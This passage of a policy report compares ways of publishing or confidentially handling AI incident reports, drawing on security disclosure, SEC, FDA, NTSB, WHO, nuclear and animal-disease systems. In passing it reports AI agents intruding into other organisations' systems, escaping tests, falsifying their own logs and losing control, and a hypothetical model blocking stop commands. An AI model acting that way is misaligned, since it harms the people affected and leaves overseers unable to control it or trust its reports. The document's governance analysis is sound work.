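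Together, the studies make it plausible that publicity has a modest benefit, but they give little support to the idea that shame alone makes companies behave better. Publicity seems to work better when customers can easily switch. Romanosky and colleagues cite research showing that restaurants' inspection scores rose and food-borne illness fell when hygiene ratings became public. Diners can easily choose another restaurant, but a business that has built its products around one AI model may find it expensive to switch.

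### Attackers and lawsuits

The risk that a public report will help attackers is greater for AI than for most software. A developer may need to retrain a model to remove a weakness, and in the meantime the same attack may also work on competitors' models.

The method of an attack can stay secret until there is a defence, but other companies still need to hear about the attack, because some attackers may already know the method. The developer shouldn't decide alone how long to wait, because it benefits from delay. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia's government about an intrusion by its agent, and that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public about an intrusion by its model.

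Publication also makes lawsuits more likely, which gives companies a reason to write guarded reports. Victims benefit if they learn from a report who harmed them, but the lawsuits may add little deterrence. Kesari found that letting victims sue reduced identity-theft complaints by only 3.4 percent.

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board publishes its reports on aviation accidents, but a federal statute prevents anyone from using the board's conclusions as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Victims can still sue and prove their case with other evidence. A similar compromise for AI incident reports would remove some of the legal risk of reporting candidly while still letting victims learn what happened.

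### An illustration with 100 incidents

As an example with invented numbers, suppose 100 AI incidents happen in a year. If the law requires publication, companies report 25 of them and the regulator publishes all 25. If the law keeps reports confidential, companies report 60 and the public learns of two of them. Under confidentiality, the regulator therefore learns of 35 more incidents and the public learns of 23 fewer.

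Which system is better depends on what the regulator does with the extra reports. This example assumes that each incident will happen again unless somebody prevents it, and that when an incident is public, the regulator, other developers and customers together prevent a repeat 60 percent of the time. Publication then prevents 15 repeats. Under confidentiality, they prevent an average of 1.2 repeats of the two publicly known incidents, and the regulator must deal with the other 58 by itself.

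If the regulator prevents 10 percent of those repeats, the confidential system prevents seven in total. If the regulator prevents 30 percent, the total is 18.6. The two systems prevent the same number when the regulator alone prevents about 24 percent. For comparison, the American hospitals in the 2012 study changed a policy after about 13 percent of the harmful events they had captured.

The result can reverse when some incidents are much more severe than others. Suppose five of the 100 incidents are severe, each doing as much harm as 20 minor ones, and the two that leak under confidentiality are severe. If companies cannot hide severe incidents, the regulator hears about all five under either system, and the 35 extra reports are all minor. If companies hide severe incidents when they fear publicity, the regulator might hear about one under publication and four under confidentiality.

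| Assumptions | Harm prevented with publication | Harm prevented with confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| All incidents equal; regulator alone prevents 10 percent of repeats | 15 | 7 |
| All incidents equal; regulator alone prevents 30 percent | 15 | 18.6 |
| Five severe incidents that nobody can hide; regulator alone prevents 30 percent | 72 | 58.5 |
| Five severe incidents that companies try to hide; regulator alone prevents 30 percent | 26.4 | 52.8 |

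The table measures harm in minor incidents. If the regulator alone prevents 30 percent of repeat incidents, publication is better when severe incidents would become public anyway, and confidentiality is better when companies can hide them. A robotaxi crash on a city street is closer to the first case, and a model that deceives its developer in a laboratory is closer to the second.

The result also depends on how many extra reports confidentiality brings in. If companies reported 30 incidents instead of 60, and all incidents were equally harmful, the regulator alone would have to prevent about 49 percent of repeats to match publication, which is almost the share it prevents with everyone else's help.

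## Can delayed, anonymised or aggregated publication serve both aims?

A fixed delay can give a regulator candid early reports and still let the public find out what happened, if someone other than the developer controls the date. Totals and anonymised summaries work less well for AI, because few serious incidents occur and few companies could have caused them. An independent investigation can produce the fullest public account, but it is slow.

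All of these compromises keep some information from some people for a time. It matters what the authority withholds, from whom, for how long, and who decides.

### How security researchers set deadlines

Someone who finds a flaw in software faces a problem similar to an AI regulator's. Publishing the flaw right away helps attackers, but if only the maker knows about it, the maker may never fix it. The usual compromise is *coordinated disclosure*, in which the finder tells the maker first and the public later, commonly after 90 days.

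Project Zero is a Google team that looks for flaws in many companies' software. Under its *90+30 policy*, a company has 90 days to release a repair. If the company meets the deadline, the team publishes the details 30 days after the release, so that users have time to install the repair. For example, if a company releases its repair on day 47, the team publishes the details on day 77.

If a company has not repaired a flaw by day 90, Project Zero publishes it, unless the company has asked for a grace period and can finish within 14 more days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the company gets seven days instead of 90. Publishing an unrepaired flaw puts users at risk, but a firm deadline gives the company a strong reason to repair it quickly.

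In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of announcing flaws before publishing their details. Within about a week of contacting a company, it would publish the company's name, the product and the deadline, but keep the technical details secret until later (Willis, 2025). The early notice is meant for businesses that build the flawed software into their own products and need to know that a repair is coming.

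An AI regulator could do the same. In the earlier warehouse-robot example, the public would learn by about 8 March 2027 which developer had lost control of a model, and could read the details by 30 May. Under California's law, the public can expect at most an anonymous mention on 1 January 2028. If an agent has already entered someone else's systems, the seven-day rule for flaws in active use is a closer parallel than the 90-day rule.

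Project Zero's deadline works because the team already has the details and can publish them without the company's help. An AI developer is often the only one that knows about its incident, so a company that fears publicity might not report at all. A delay gives the company time to make repairs and prepare a statement, but the published report will still name it. Companies are therefore probably less candid under delayed publication than under permanent secrecy, but more candid than under immediate publication, though nobody seems to have measured the difference.

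### Four business days, unless the Attorney General agrees to wait

By default, American securities law requires a listed company to publicly disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is *material*, meaning that a reasonable investor would want to know about it. The company must describe what happened and the likely effect on its business, but can leave out technical details if publishing them would hamper its response.

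Only the US Attorney General can approve a delay on grounds of national security or public safety. According to guidelines from the Department of Justice (2023), the delay can last up to 30 days and may be extended by another 30. In extraordinary circumstances, a risk to national security can justify a final 60 days.

The department asks whether announcing the incident would be dangerous, not whether the incident itself was. For example, it might approve a delay if the attackers used a flaw that nobody can fix yet, or if the police are about to arrest them. It can also delay only part of the announcement. An AI law could adopt this test, since many alarming incidents would be safe to announce.

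The telephone company AT&T received two such delays, which the Justice Department approved on 9 May and 5 June 2024. *AT&T discloses information to SEC on cyber incident* (Friedman, 2024) reported that the company learned on 19 April that someone claimed to have copied its call logs, and told the public on 12 July that the theft affected nearly all its customers. The stolen records contained no names, but AT&T acknowledged in its filing, reproduced by Board Cybersecurity (2024), that online tools can often match a name to a phone number.

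Customers therefore waited 84 days to learn that a thief might know whom they had called. The department told Scripps News that the case met the standard for a delay, but the reason remained unclear, so outsiders couldn't check whether the delay was justified. A regulator that delays announcing an AI incident could avoid this problem by publishing its reasons afterwards.

Some critics think the securities rule forces companies to publish too much. Peirce (2023), a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) who voted against the rule, called its exception for law enforcement too narrow. In May 2025, five banking associations asked the SEC to scrap the disclosure requirement, according to DLA Piper's *The Future of the SEC's Cybersecurity Disclosure Rules* (2025). The associations would retain confidential reporting to bank regulators.

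The banks argue that an announcement shows other criminals which companies are vulnerable. Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a think tank, replies in American Banker's *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule* that companies don't have to reveal how the attackers got in. Anjelica Dortch, a banking lobbyist, counters that AI systems could watch for new announcements and probe every company named. American Banker cites research from 2024 and January 2025 suggesting that AI had changed hacking only modestly, but this predates the break-ins of 2026, so Dortch's worry deserves more weight now.

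The banks also argue that a victim that must soon announce an attack is in a weaker position to negotiate a ransom. One gang tried to pressure its victim by reporting it to the SEC. An AI developer could face the same pressure if criminals stole a model's weights and threatened to release them.

### How a delay becomes indefinite

A deadline does little to speed disclosure if the company controls when it starts. The SEC's four days begin only when the company decides that an incident is material. It must decide "without unreasonable delay", which Gerding (2023), an SEC official, said allows time for an informed decision. A law firm cited by American Banker counted 29 companies that made the mandatory disclosure over two years, and 50 that used a voluntary filing meant for incidents they had not judged material. Some of those 50 may have been unusually open, and others may have been playing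 down a serious attack.

Extensions are another weakness. The Justice Department can approve at most 120 days of delay in total, but the SEC can then grant more time, and its rule sets no maximum.

For AI, the most dangerous condition for delaying publication would be "until the problem is fixed", because a developer that has to retrain its model may never be sure that the behaviour has gone. "Until the investigation is complete" has the same defect. OpenAI took a month to tell Australia about its agent's intrusion, which it did by writing to a general public inbox, and later admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Fischer and Presta.

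A law could prevent this by setting one publication date for the basic facts, such as the developer's name and the harm done, and allowing extensions only for details of how an attack was carried out. An official outside the company would approve each extension in writing, and the regulator would publish the number of extensions in force.

A delayed announcement can still become a focusing event, because legislators and the public learn of the incident at the same time. But it will probably create less pressure if the company can say it solved the problem months ago.

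### How the FDA hid millions of device reports

Aggregated publication replaces individual reports with totals. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ran a programme that summarised reports about medical devices, but for most of its history the public did not see the totals.

Manufacturers must tell the FDA when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or malfunctions in a way that could. The agency normally puts these reports in a public database called MAUDE. According to KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*, about 15 staff once faced thousands of reports a month, many of them almost identical. Larry Kessler, an FDA official at the time, proposed letting manufacturers send a periodic spreadsheet of well-known problems instead. Reviewers could then look for new problems or sudden increases.

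The FDA called this *alternative summary reporting*. It granted 108 exemptions from 1997 onwards, according to Shuren's *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*. The spreadsheets did not go into MAUDE. The FDA at first published a list of the exempted devices but later stopped. Robert Califf, the agency's deputy commissioner and then its commissioner between 2015 and 2017, told KFF Health News that he had never heard of the programme.

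Surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue, were among the exempted devices. In 2016 manufacturers filed 84 public reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while nearly 10,000 malfunction reports went into the hidden files. A few years earlier, the surgeon Douglas Kwazneski searched MAUDE after a stapler locked up during an operation, and found nothing. When he surveyed leading surgeons, more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

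An incomplete database can mislead people more than no database would, because a doctor who finds few reports may conclude that a device is safe. Companies could exploit these gaps. A former device-company manager told KFF Health News that sales staff could print out the public reports for a doctor and ignore the reports that were not public.

ICIJ, an international network of investigative reporters, first showed that manufacturers had used the programme to conceal thousands of apparent breast-implant injuries. On 7 March 2019, KFF Health News revealed that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into the hidden files since 2016. The FDA's commissioner had no immediate plans to release them, according to KFF Health News' *Device-Safety Experts To FDA*. But that June the agency cancelled the last exemptions and published reports going back to 1999.

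The FDA's *Adverse Event Reporting Data Files* puts the total at more than 6 million events. Journalists counted 5.7 million by including each report number only once, according to KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database*. About 2.4 million concerned blood glucose meters and more than 66,000 staplers. The files also included 176 deaths, 59 of which the programme's own rules should have excluded. The release was still incomplete, because the FDA did not publish the codes describing harm to patients until February 2022, according to its *MDR Data Files*.

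The FDA began reviewing stapler safety soon after the March 2019 story and later moved the devices into a more strictly regulated class. It had been receiving the hidden stapler reports since 2001, so a lack of data can't explain the timing, and publicity probably played a large part. It is less clear how much patients gained, or how dangerous staplers were, because the totals don't show how many operations went well.

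The main problem was the lack of public totals, rather than aggregation itself. If MAUDE had contained one line a year stating how many stapler malfunctions manufacturers had reported, Kwazneski could have found it. The FDA began requiring public totals of this kind in 2017. Its replacement programme also publishes its summaries and does not accept reports of deaths or serious injuries. But one entry can still represent more than 100 events, so anyone who counts entries will underestimate the number of events.

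Published totals work best for common events that resemble one another. OpenAI's count of more than 80 losses of control would be useful if every developer published such a figure each quarter, using the same definition, along with the number of hours its agents had run. Critical safety incidents are likely to be much rarer and more varied, so readers would learn little from a total.

### Two incidents and five developers

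California's annual summary must leave out the developer's name, but removing names works badly when there are few developers. Suppose a law covers five developers, and two of them have one incident each in a year.

The regulator could write that "two incidents occurred, both involving loss of control". This would protect the five companies fairly well, because a reader with no other information would give each a 40 percent chance of having had an incident. But the other developers would not know what to check in their own models.

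A more useful summary would explain that in March a model controlling warehouse robots blocked commands to stop, two workers were injured, and the developer cut off the model's access to robots. Engineers elsewhere could then test for the same behaviour, but they could also work out whose model it was. If only two of the five developers supply warehouses, the mention of warehouse robots narrows the candidates to two, and any customer whose robots lost the model in March would know which developer it was.

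NASA can leave much more detail in a pilot's anonymised report than Cal OES can leave in a developer's, because there are far more pilots than developers. A yes-or-no fact can halve the number of possible sources, so three such facts can be enough to identify one company among five. Identifying one pilot among 100,000 would take at least 17.

Even the vague version might not conceal the two developers' identities for long. The three developers that had no incident would have good reason to say so, and the state laws against false statements about catastrophic risk would make their denials more believable. Once all three had issued denials, readers could identify the other two by elimination.

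The number may also be lower than five. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* found that in January 2026 only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to meet SB 53's definition of a frontier developer, and only OpenAI was known to be a large one. More companies have probably crossed the threshold since then.

Combining the summaries of several states would do little to protect companies that report, because the same few companies report to all of them. Collecting near misses might help more. Readers could still narrow each report to five companies, but if every company had reported dozens of near misses, being linked to one of them would do a company little harm.

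A regulator could also share the lesson from an incident without the details. It could advise every developer to test whether its model can override a stop command, without mentioning warehouses, March or the injuries. Or it could give other developers the full account if they agree to keep it secret. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, favours timely notice to "the right sets of actors". Either method could prevent a repeat, but voters and legislators would not learn from it that two people had been hurt.

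Anonymous summaries could inform legislation. CalMatters suggests that California's first summary may clarify how capable models are of attacking infrastructure or acting without human direction. Legislators can respond to a danger without knowing which company caused it, though they will find it harder to interest the public in an incident if the summary omits names and places.

### How the NTSB separates facts from blame

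The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, usually names the companies involved. It encourages cooperation in other ways, mainly by publishing in stages and by keeping its conclusions out of damages suits. A major aviation investigation usually runs like this:

1. Investigators collect evidence. The airline, the manufacturer, the FAA and the pilots' union can contribute technical experts, but not lawyers or insurers.
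2. The NTSB publishes a preliminary report, usually within about 30 days. It gives the known facts without stating a cause.
3. The NTSB opens a public file of evidence, such as interviews and test results.
4. The final report, often one to two years after the accident, gives the probable cause and recommends changes. If a danger can't wait, the NTSB can issue urgent recommendations earlier.

The ban on using the NTSB's conclusions in damages suits does not cover the facts its investigators gather, but it may still encourage candour. In a survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery, though people don't always do what they say they would in surveys.

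Wei and Heim also credit the NTSB's lack of regulatory power and its insulation from politics. Companies have less to fear from an investigator that can't fine them, and taking part gives them access to information about the accident. But the NTSB can only recommend changes, so another authority has to enforce them.

The closest AI equivalent to an NTSB investigation so far is METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI limited what the researchers could study. The NTSB chooses its own questions and can legally demand evidence. An AI board would need the same powers, and quickly. Aircraft carry flight recorders built to survive a crash, while OpenAI's agents falsified some of their own logs. The developer could also replace the model before a two-year investigation ended, so the preliminary facts would matter even more than in aviation.

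### What researchers propose for AI

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the research organisation GovAI, comes closest to the NTSB's approach. It recommends independently investigating sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, setting rules on which data developers must preserve, and requiring more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer. Better tracing might have shortened the four months it took to connect OpenAI to the RubyGems activity.

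GovAI proposes trying out *safe harbours* to encourage early and candid reports. These protect a company from some penalties if it meets set conditions. Developers would also have to plan repairs, and someone would check that they carried them out.

Ziosi and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, put more weight on checking developers' claims. They support SB 53's approach of letting companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify it. Verification could improve confidential reports without making them public. One of them has since joined Cal OES, which may help these ideas reach the office that receives the reports.

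Few systems achieve both learning and accountability, so Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need several. For example, voluntary reports could go to a body without enforcement powers.

The main disagreement is over near misses. GovAI would make reporting them mandatory, while Wei and Heim note that near-miss reporting systems are usually voluntary and that researchers agree these systems should not punish people who report themselves. A mandatory rule with a strong safe harbour might satisfy both positions, whereas a voluntary one would do little about a company that prefers to stay silent.

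The three proposals overlap partly because Kevin Wei helped write two of them and began one while at GovAI. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies would be.

None of GovAI's seven recommendations requires publication. The brief proposes that developers' lessons be "shared across industry", which could prevent repeat incidents without informing the public. To serve accountability as well, a law based on these recommendations would need to set a publication date.

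A regulator could use different methods for different incidents. For a serious injury, it could name the developer within a week, publish the details after 90 days and ask an independent board to investigate. For minor escapes from tests, quarterly totals might be enough. The ratings below are rough judgments, because nobody has tested these methods against each other for AI incidents.

| Method | Candour | Speed of public warning | Learning | Accountability | Political effect | Conditions it needs |
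|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed publication | Medium | Fast if the basic facts come out first, otherwise slow | High once the details are public | High | Medium to high, but weaker after a long delay | A fixed date, and an outside official who decides on extensions |
| Published totals | High | Slow | Medium for common events, low for rare ones | Low unless totals name companies | Low to medium | Many similar events, shared definitions and figures for how much the systems ran |
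| Anonymised accounts | High only if readers can't guess the company | Medium | Medium to high, depending on detail | Low | Low to medium | Many possible companies, or incidents that carry little stigma |
| Independent investigation | Medium, higher with limits on use in court | Weeks for the first facts, a year or more for causes | Highest | High if a regulator enforces the recommendations | High | Legal access to logs, preserved evidence, expert staff and freedom to choose the questions |

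## How do international bodies turn confidential notices into public alerts?

The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, receives confidential outbreak reports from governments. Its rules list when it may share them without a government's consent. The nuclear safety system has separate channels for emergencies, lessons and public information, and the animal-health system publishes notices almost as soon as they arrive. AI has parts of these systems, but no international body to which governments must report incidents.

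### How a government notifies WHO

The International Health Regulations bind almost every country. Their current text, in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), makes governments report any event that *may* become an international emergency. The process usually runs like this:

1. Doctors or local officials notice unusual illness and alert the national authorities, who have 48 hours to assess an urgent event.
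2. The authorities ask four questions. Is the effect on public health serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Is there a significant risk of international spread? Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade? If at least two answers are yes, the country must notify WHO. Smallpox, polio, SARS and new types of influenza qualify automatically.
3. The country notifies WHO within 24 hours of the assessment, through a *national focal point*, an office that WHO can reach at any time. It then keeps sending details such as laboratory results and the number of deaths.
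4. If the event falls short of the test, or the authorities know too little to apply it, the country should still keep WHO informed.

The 24-hour limit for notifying WHO starts when officials finish their assessment, so a country that assesses slowly gets more time. A slow investigator might gain time in the same way under California's AI law. A country that takes all the time allowed for both assessment and notification notifies WHO three days after its national authorities hear of an urgent event. New York's AI law also allows three days, but mostly for events that have already hurt someone.

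WHO can act on news reports and other unofficial sources without waiting for a notification, but it must first ask the country concerned to verify them. The country then has 24 hours to reply or acknowledge the request, and to send whatever information is available. Other countries must also tell WHO, within 24 hours if practicable, when they find imported cases, so a government that hides an outbreak risks having another country report it.

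### When WHO can share a confidential report

Under Article 11 of the regulations, WHO can't make a country's notification generally available to other governments unless the country agrees or one of these conditions applies:

- WHO has declared an international emergency.
- WHO has confirmed that the disease is spreading internationally.
- Control measures are unlikely to stop the spread, or the country lacks the capacity to carry them out.
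- The movement of travellers or goods calls for immediate international controls.

WHO must consult the country before sharing the information, but the country has no veto. Governments receive urgent information through the Event Information System, a restricted website.

The rule for telling the public is stricter than the rule for telling governments. WHO may publish information from a notification after sharing it with governments, but only if other information about the event is already public and people need an authoritative account. If nobody outside government has heard of an outbreak, Article 11 gives WHO no clear power to publish the notification, however dangerous the disease. WHO may therefore be able to publish only after a leak to a newspaper, for example. It usually publishes on a web page called Disease Outbreak News.

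WHO can raise a worldwide alarm by declaring a *public health emergency of international concern*, an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated international response. WHO's Director-General decides after consulting the affected country and a committee of outside experts. If the country still disagrees after 48 hours, the process continues anyway. After a declaration, WHO recommends measures such as testing or travel advice, but governments don't have to follow them.

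### Who learned what in the first month of COVID-19

WHO first heard about COVID-19 from public sources. On 30 December 2019, the health commission in Wuhan, China, sent urgent notices to the city's hospitals about pneumonia of unknown cause. A Chinese business publication reported on one of the notices the next morning. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021), a review requested by WHO's member states, describes three ways the news reached WHO that day. WHO's monitoring software picked up a translation of the story, Taiwan's disease-control agency wrote to ask about the media reports, and WHO's office in China noticed a public bulletin from the Wuhan commission.

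WHO later corrected its account of that day. In a timeline from April 2020, WHO (2020) wrote that the Wuhan commission had "reported" the cases. In the June version that replaced it, WHO (2020) explained that its staff had found the commission's statement on the commission's website. The difference matters because posting a bulletin on a city website is not the same as notifying WHO.

| Date | What happened | Who learned of it |
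|---|---|---|
| 30 December 2019 | The Wuhan commission sends urgent notices | Hospitals in Wuhan |
| 31 December | A news story and a public bulletin describe the outbreak | Anyone who saw them, including WHO and Taiwan |
| 1 January 2020 | WHO asks China for information | WHO and China |
| 3 January | China gives WHO initial information on 44 cases | WHO |
| 4 January | WHO posts a short message on Twitter | The public |
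| 5 January | WHO issues a detailed notice on its restricted site and a public outbreak report | All governments and the public |
| 11 January | The virus's genetic sequence becomes public | Researchers everywhere |
| 13 January | Thailand confirms the first case outside China | Governments and the public |
| 20 January | Chinese experts confirm on television that the virus spreads between people | The public |
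| 23 January | WHO's expert committee splits evenly on whether this is an emergency | Governments and the public |
| 30 January | WHO declares an emergency | Governments and the public |

The restricted website gave governments little or no head start over the public, because WHO published its outbreak report on the same day. Some authorities had already acted on public information. *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021), the companion volume by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, notes that Taiwan and Hong Kong had announced screening for incoming travellers by 1 January, four days before WHO's detailed notice.

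It is hard to tell from these dates whether China broke the 24-hour rule. A cluster of severe pneumonia with no known cause was arguably both serious and unexpected, which would have been enough to require a notification. But the time limit ran from the end of China's own assessment, and outsiders don't know when that was. It is also unclear whether China broke the rule on verification. WHO asked for information on 1 January and again on 2 January, but made its formal request for verification only on 3 January, the day China replied. The reply looks late only if the earlier requests count.

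The public learned of the outbreak within a day but waited almost three weeks longer for a clear answer about whether the virus spread between people. On 14 January, a WHO official told journalists that limited spread between people was possible. The same day, WHO tweeted that preliminary Chinese investigations had found "no clear evidence" of it. Both statements could be true, but a health minister who read only the tweet would have had little reason to act quickly.

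WHO's warnings depended on what China told it and on what people in China made public. The Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China* describes gaps in the information China shared and attempts by Chinese authorities to discipline people who spoke publicly about the epidemic. Such punishment also weakens WHO's power to use unofficial sources, because it leaves fewer of them.

### What the reviewers blamed for the delay

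The panel found that WHO spread the first alert quickly, but that the alert system as a whole was too slow for an airborne virus. It contrasted the fast exchange of news and scientific data online with the slow pace of the regulations, which require verification and confidentiality at each step. It concluded that the regulations "serve to constrain rather than facilitate rapid action".

The panel also thought WHO should have been more cautious about the virus. WHO based its advice on the evidence available at the time, which did not yet prove that the virus spread between people. The panel argued that WHO could have told countries to assume it did until there was evidence against it, because respiratory diseases often spread that way. The panel acknowledged that it had the benefit of hindsight. Assuming spread before it is proven would also produce more false alarms.

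The panel thought the outbreak probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January, eight days before WHO declared one. Several members of the expert committee had wanted more information before deciding. They also disliked that the regulations had no level of warning short of an emergency.

The delay after the declaration was longer. On 30 January, there were 98 known cases in 18 countries outside China, and the committee believed that countries could still stop the virus with strong measures. Most countries did not respond forcefully until March. By 11 March, when WHO began calling the outbreak a pandemic, 114 countries had reported 118,000 cases. The panel called February a "lost month" and said that many governments had not appreciated the threat or known how to respond, and that waiting had seemed less disruptive than acting while the danger was uncertain.

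Every government had received the alert, so secrecy can't explain why some were slow to act in February. An alert is much more useful to a government that has already decided how to respond, and the countries that acted early, including several in East Asia, often had procedures left over from the SARS epidemic of 2003.

A public alert doesn't force a country to release information it still holds. Global Issues' *WHO continues to urge China to share data five years after COVID-19* (2024) reports that on 31 December 2024, WHO was still asking China for data on the origins of COVID-19.

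### What changed in September 2025

In 2024, WHO's member states agreed to amend the regulations, and the changes took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025. Amendments to the regulations bind every country that doesn't reject them by a deadline. The United States and a few other countries rejected these amendments, mainly on grounds of national sovereignty. The separate Pandemic Agreement, by contrast, needs countries to ratify it, as the South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries, points out.

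Some of the changes strengthen the duty to share information. A country with an event that does not meet the notification test now "should" keep WHO informed, where the old text said it "may". If a country refuses WHO's offer to help assess an outbreak and the risk is great enough, WHO now "should" tell other governments what it knows, taking the country's views into account, where previously it was only permitted to. "Should" is still weaker than "shall", and the amended articles on notification and verification set no penalty for failing to share information.

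The amendments also created a higher level of alarm, the *pandemic emergency*, for a communicable disease that has spread widely, or is at high risk of doing so, and threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. This might have helped in February 2020, when many governments did not realise that WHO had already declared what was then its highest level of alarm. The committee that split in January would not have benefited, because its members wanted a level below an emergency.

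Article 11's conditions for sharing information barely changed. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response had asked in 2021, in *Expert independent panel calls for urgent reform of pandemic prevention and response*, for WHO to have the power to publish outbreak information immediately and without approval. Governments did not grant that power, which suggests that a similar one would be hard to obtain for AI.

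### Three channels for nuclear incidents

Nuclear safety separates three tasks that the health regulations largely combine: warning other countries, sharing technical lessons and informing the public.

Governments adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* within months of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. If an accident could send a significant amount of radioactive material across a border, the country responsible must "forthwith" notify any country that may be affected. It can do this directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It must also notify the IAEA itself, which passes the warning on to its members. Recipients may generally use the technical details without restriction, unless the notifying country provides them in confidence.

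The convention sets no fixed deadline for notification and relies on the responsible country to come forward. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium that no country admitted releasing. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear site, but Russia denied that there had been an accident.

Countries share technical lessons through a second, mostly closed system, the International Reporting System for Operating Experience, which collects reports on unusual events at nuclear power plants, including many that harmed nobody. Each country appoints authorised users who submit its reports and circulate other countries' reports at home, and the IAEA regularly convenes these users to discuss the reports. Under OECD rules for the system, reports are "Restricted" unless otherwise specified, and participants should receive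 them within three working days.

The public gets a summary of the lessons. An IAEA/NEA overview covers 246 reports from 2015 to 2017 and groups them into human performance, equipment, and management and oversight. That is about 82 reports a year from roughly 450 reactors worldwide. Countries evidently report only the events they consider instructive, so the number of reports is a poor measure of how often things go wrong.

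The third channel is the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which is used to tell the public how serious an event is. It runs from 1 to 7, and each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Chernobyl and the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan are the only events rated level 7.

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale can rate events that released no radiation. In 1989, a fire at the Vandellòs power plant in Spain damaged several safety systems but released no radiation, and it is rated level 3 because so few protections were left. A similar scale for AI could give a high rating to an incident in which an agent escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems, even if nobody was hurt. California's definition of a critical safety incident has no middle levels, so events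 that don't meet it go unreported.

One weakness is that each country rates its own events. Japan rated Fukushima at level 4 on 12 March 2011, then raised it to 5 six days later and to 7 on 12 April. Much of the delay came from uncertainty about how much radiation had escaped, but for a month the official rating was far too low. An AI developer that rated its own incidents would face the same uncertainty and a stronger temptation to choose a low rating.

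### Fast publication of animal diseases

Governments report animal diseases to the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH). When a listed disease such as foot-and-mouth appears in a country for the first time or returns after an absence, the veterinary authority must notify WOAH within 24 hours of confirming it. The authority then sends weekly updates until the outbreak ends or the situation stabilises. WOAH publishes the notices in a public online database.

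Importing countries can therefore react within days, and a single notice can be very expensive for the reporting country. The United States announced its first case of mad cow disease in December 2003. Dozens of countries banned American beef, and export volume was about 80 percent lower in 2004 than in 2003. After Canada found a case in May 2003, Ralph Klein, the premier of Alberta, said that a self-respecting rancher would have shot the cow, buried it and kept quiet.

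Such losses give governments and farmers a reason to hide disease, but it is hard to measure how often they do, since successful concealment leaves no record. One of the better tests comes from human disease. The economist Ramanan Laxminarayan and two colleagues studied meningitis reports to WHO from 54 African countries between 1966 and 2002. Fewer countries reported cases after 1988, when an outbreak led to stricter vaccination requirements for pilgrims to Mecca. After 1996, when a new international scheme supplied vaccines to countries that reported outbreaks, some countries that had not reported before began to do so.

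These are correlations over a long period in which much else changed, but both fit the idea that governments respond to the harm or benefit they expect from reporting. Willingness alone isn't enough, though. *Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, a plan for a study of reporting delays, points out that a country must also be able to detect an outbreak and get the news to its national authorities.

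WOAH reduces the trade losses countries face when they report disease by recommending limits on how other countries respond. Under its standards, a country can keep exporting from disease-free regions, and importers should not ban its poultry just because it has found bird flu in wild birds. World Trade Organization rules give these standards some force, since a country that imposes stricter measures may have to justify them scientifically. Many countries still impose broader bans than the standards recommend.

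### Which parts exist for AI

The table compares the three older systems with what exists for AI. Turning a confidential notice into a public alert seems to require all five parts, though no older system has a perfect version of every part.

| Part | Human disease | Nuclear accidents | Animal disease | AI incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty on governments to notify | Yes, within 24 hours of assessment | Yes, "forthwith", if significant contamination may cross a border | Yes, within 24 hours of confirmation | Only inside the EU, from December 2027 |
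| Independent recipient | WHO | IAEA | WOAH | None worldwide |
| Use of other sources | Yes, with a right to ask for verification | Limited | Yes, though it relies on countries to confirm | News monitoring, with no right to ask for verification |
| Rule for releasing information | Article 11 | IAEA passes on warnings | Publication by default | No international rule |
| Common measure of severity | Two levels of emergency | Seven levels | List of notifiable diseases | OECD definitions, with no official ratings |

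Existing AI laws mostly place duties on companies. The EU comes closest to a duty on governments, because national authorities will have to pass reports about high-risk systems to the European Commission. But the Commission also enforces the AI Act, so it lacks the neutrality that attracted pilots to NASA's aviation reporting system. The Commission can share confidential reports with regulators outside the EU only under an agreement that protects their confidentiality.

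In February 2025, the OECD published a common reporting framework for AI incidents. It has 29 criteria for describing an event, such as the harm, its severity, the people affected and the AI system involved. Only some are mandatory, so countries can adapt the rest to their own laws. In the earlier example of warehouse robots that injured workers in Ohio and Belgium, an analyst could quickly see the connection if both countries recorded the accidents in the same format and named the model.

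But the framework is only a template. It doesn't require anyone to report, and it neither sets a deadline nor creates an office to receive confidential notices. The OECD has also defined terms ranging from "AI hazard" to "AI disaster", which could form the basis of a severity scale. No one is currently responsible for officially rating each event, so two governments could describe the same incident differently.

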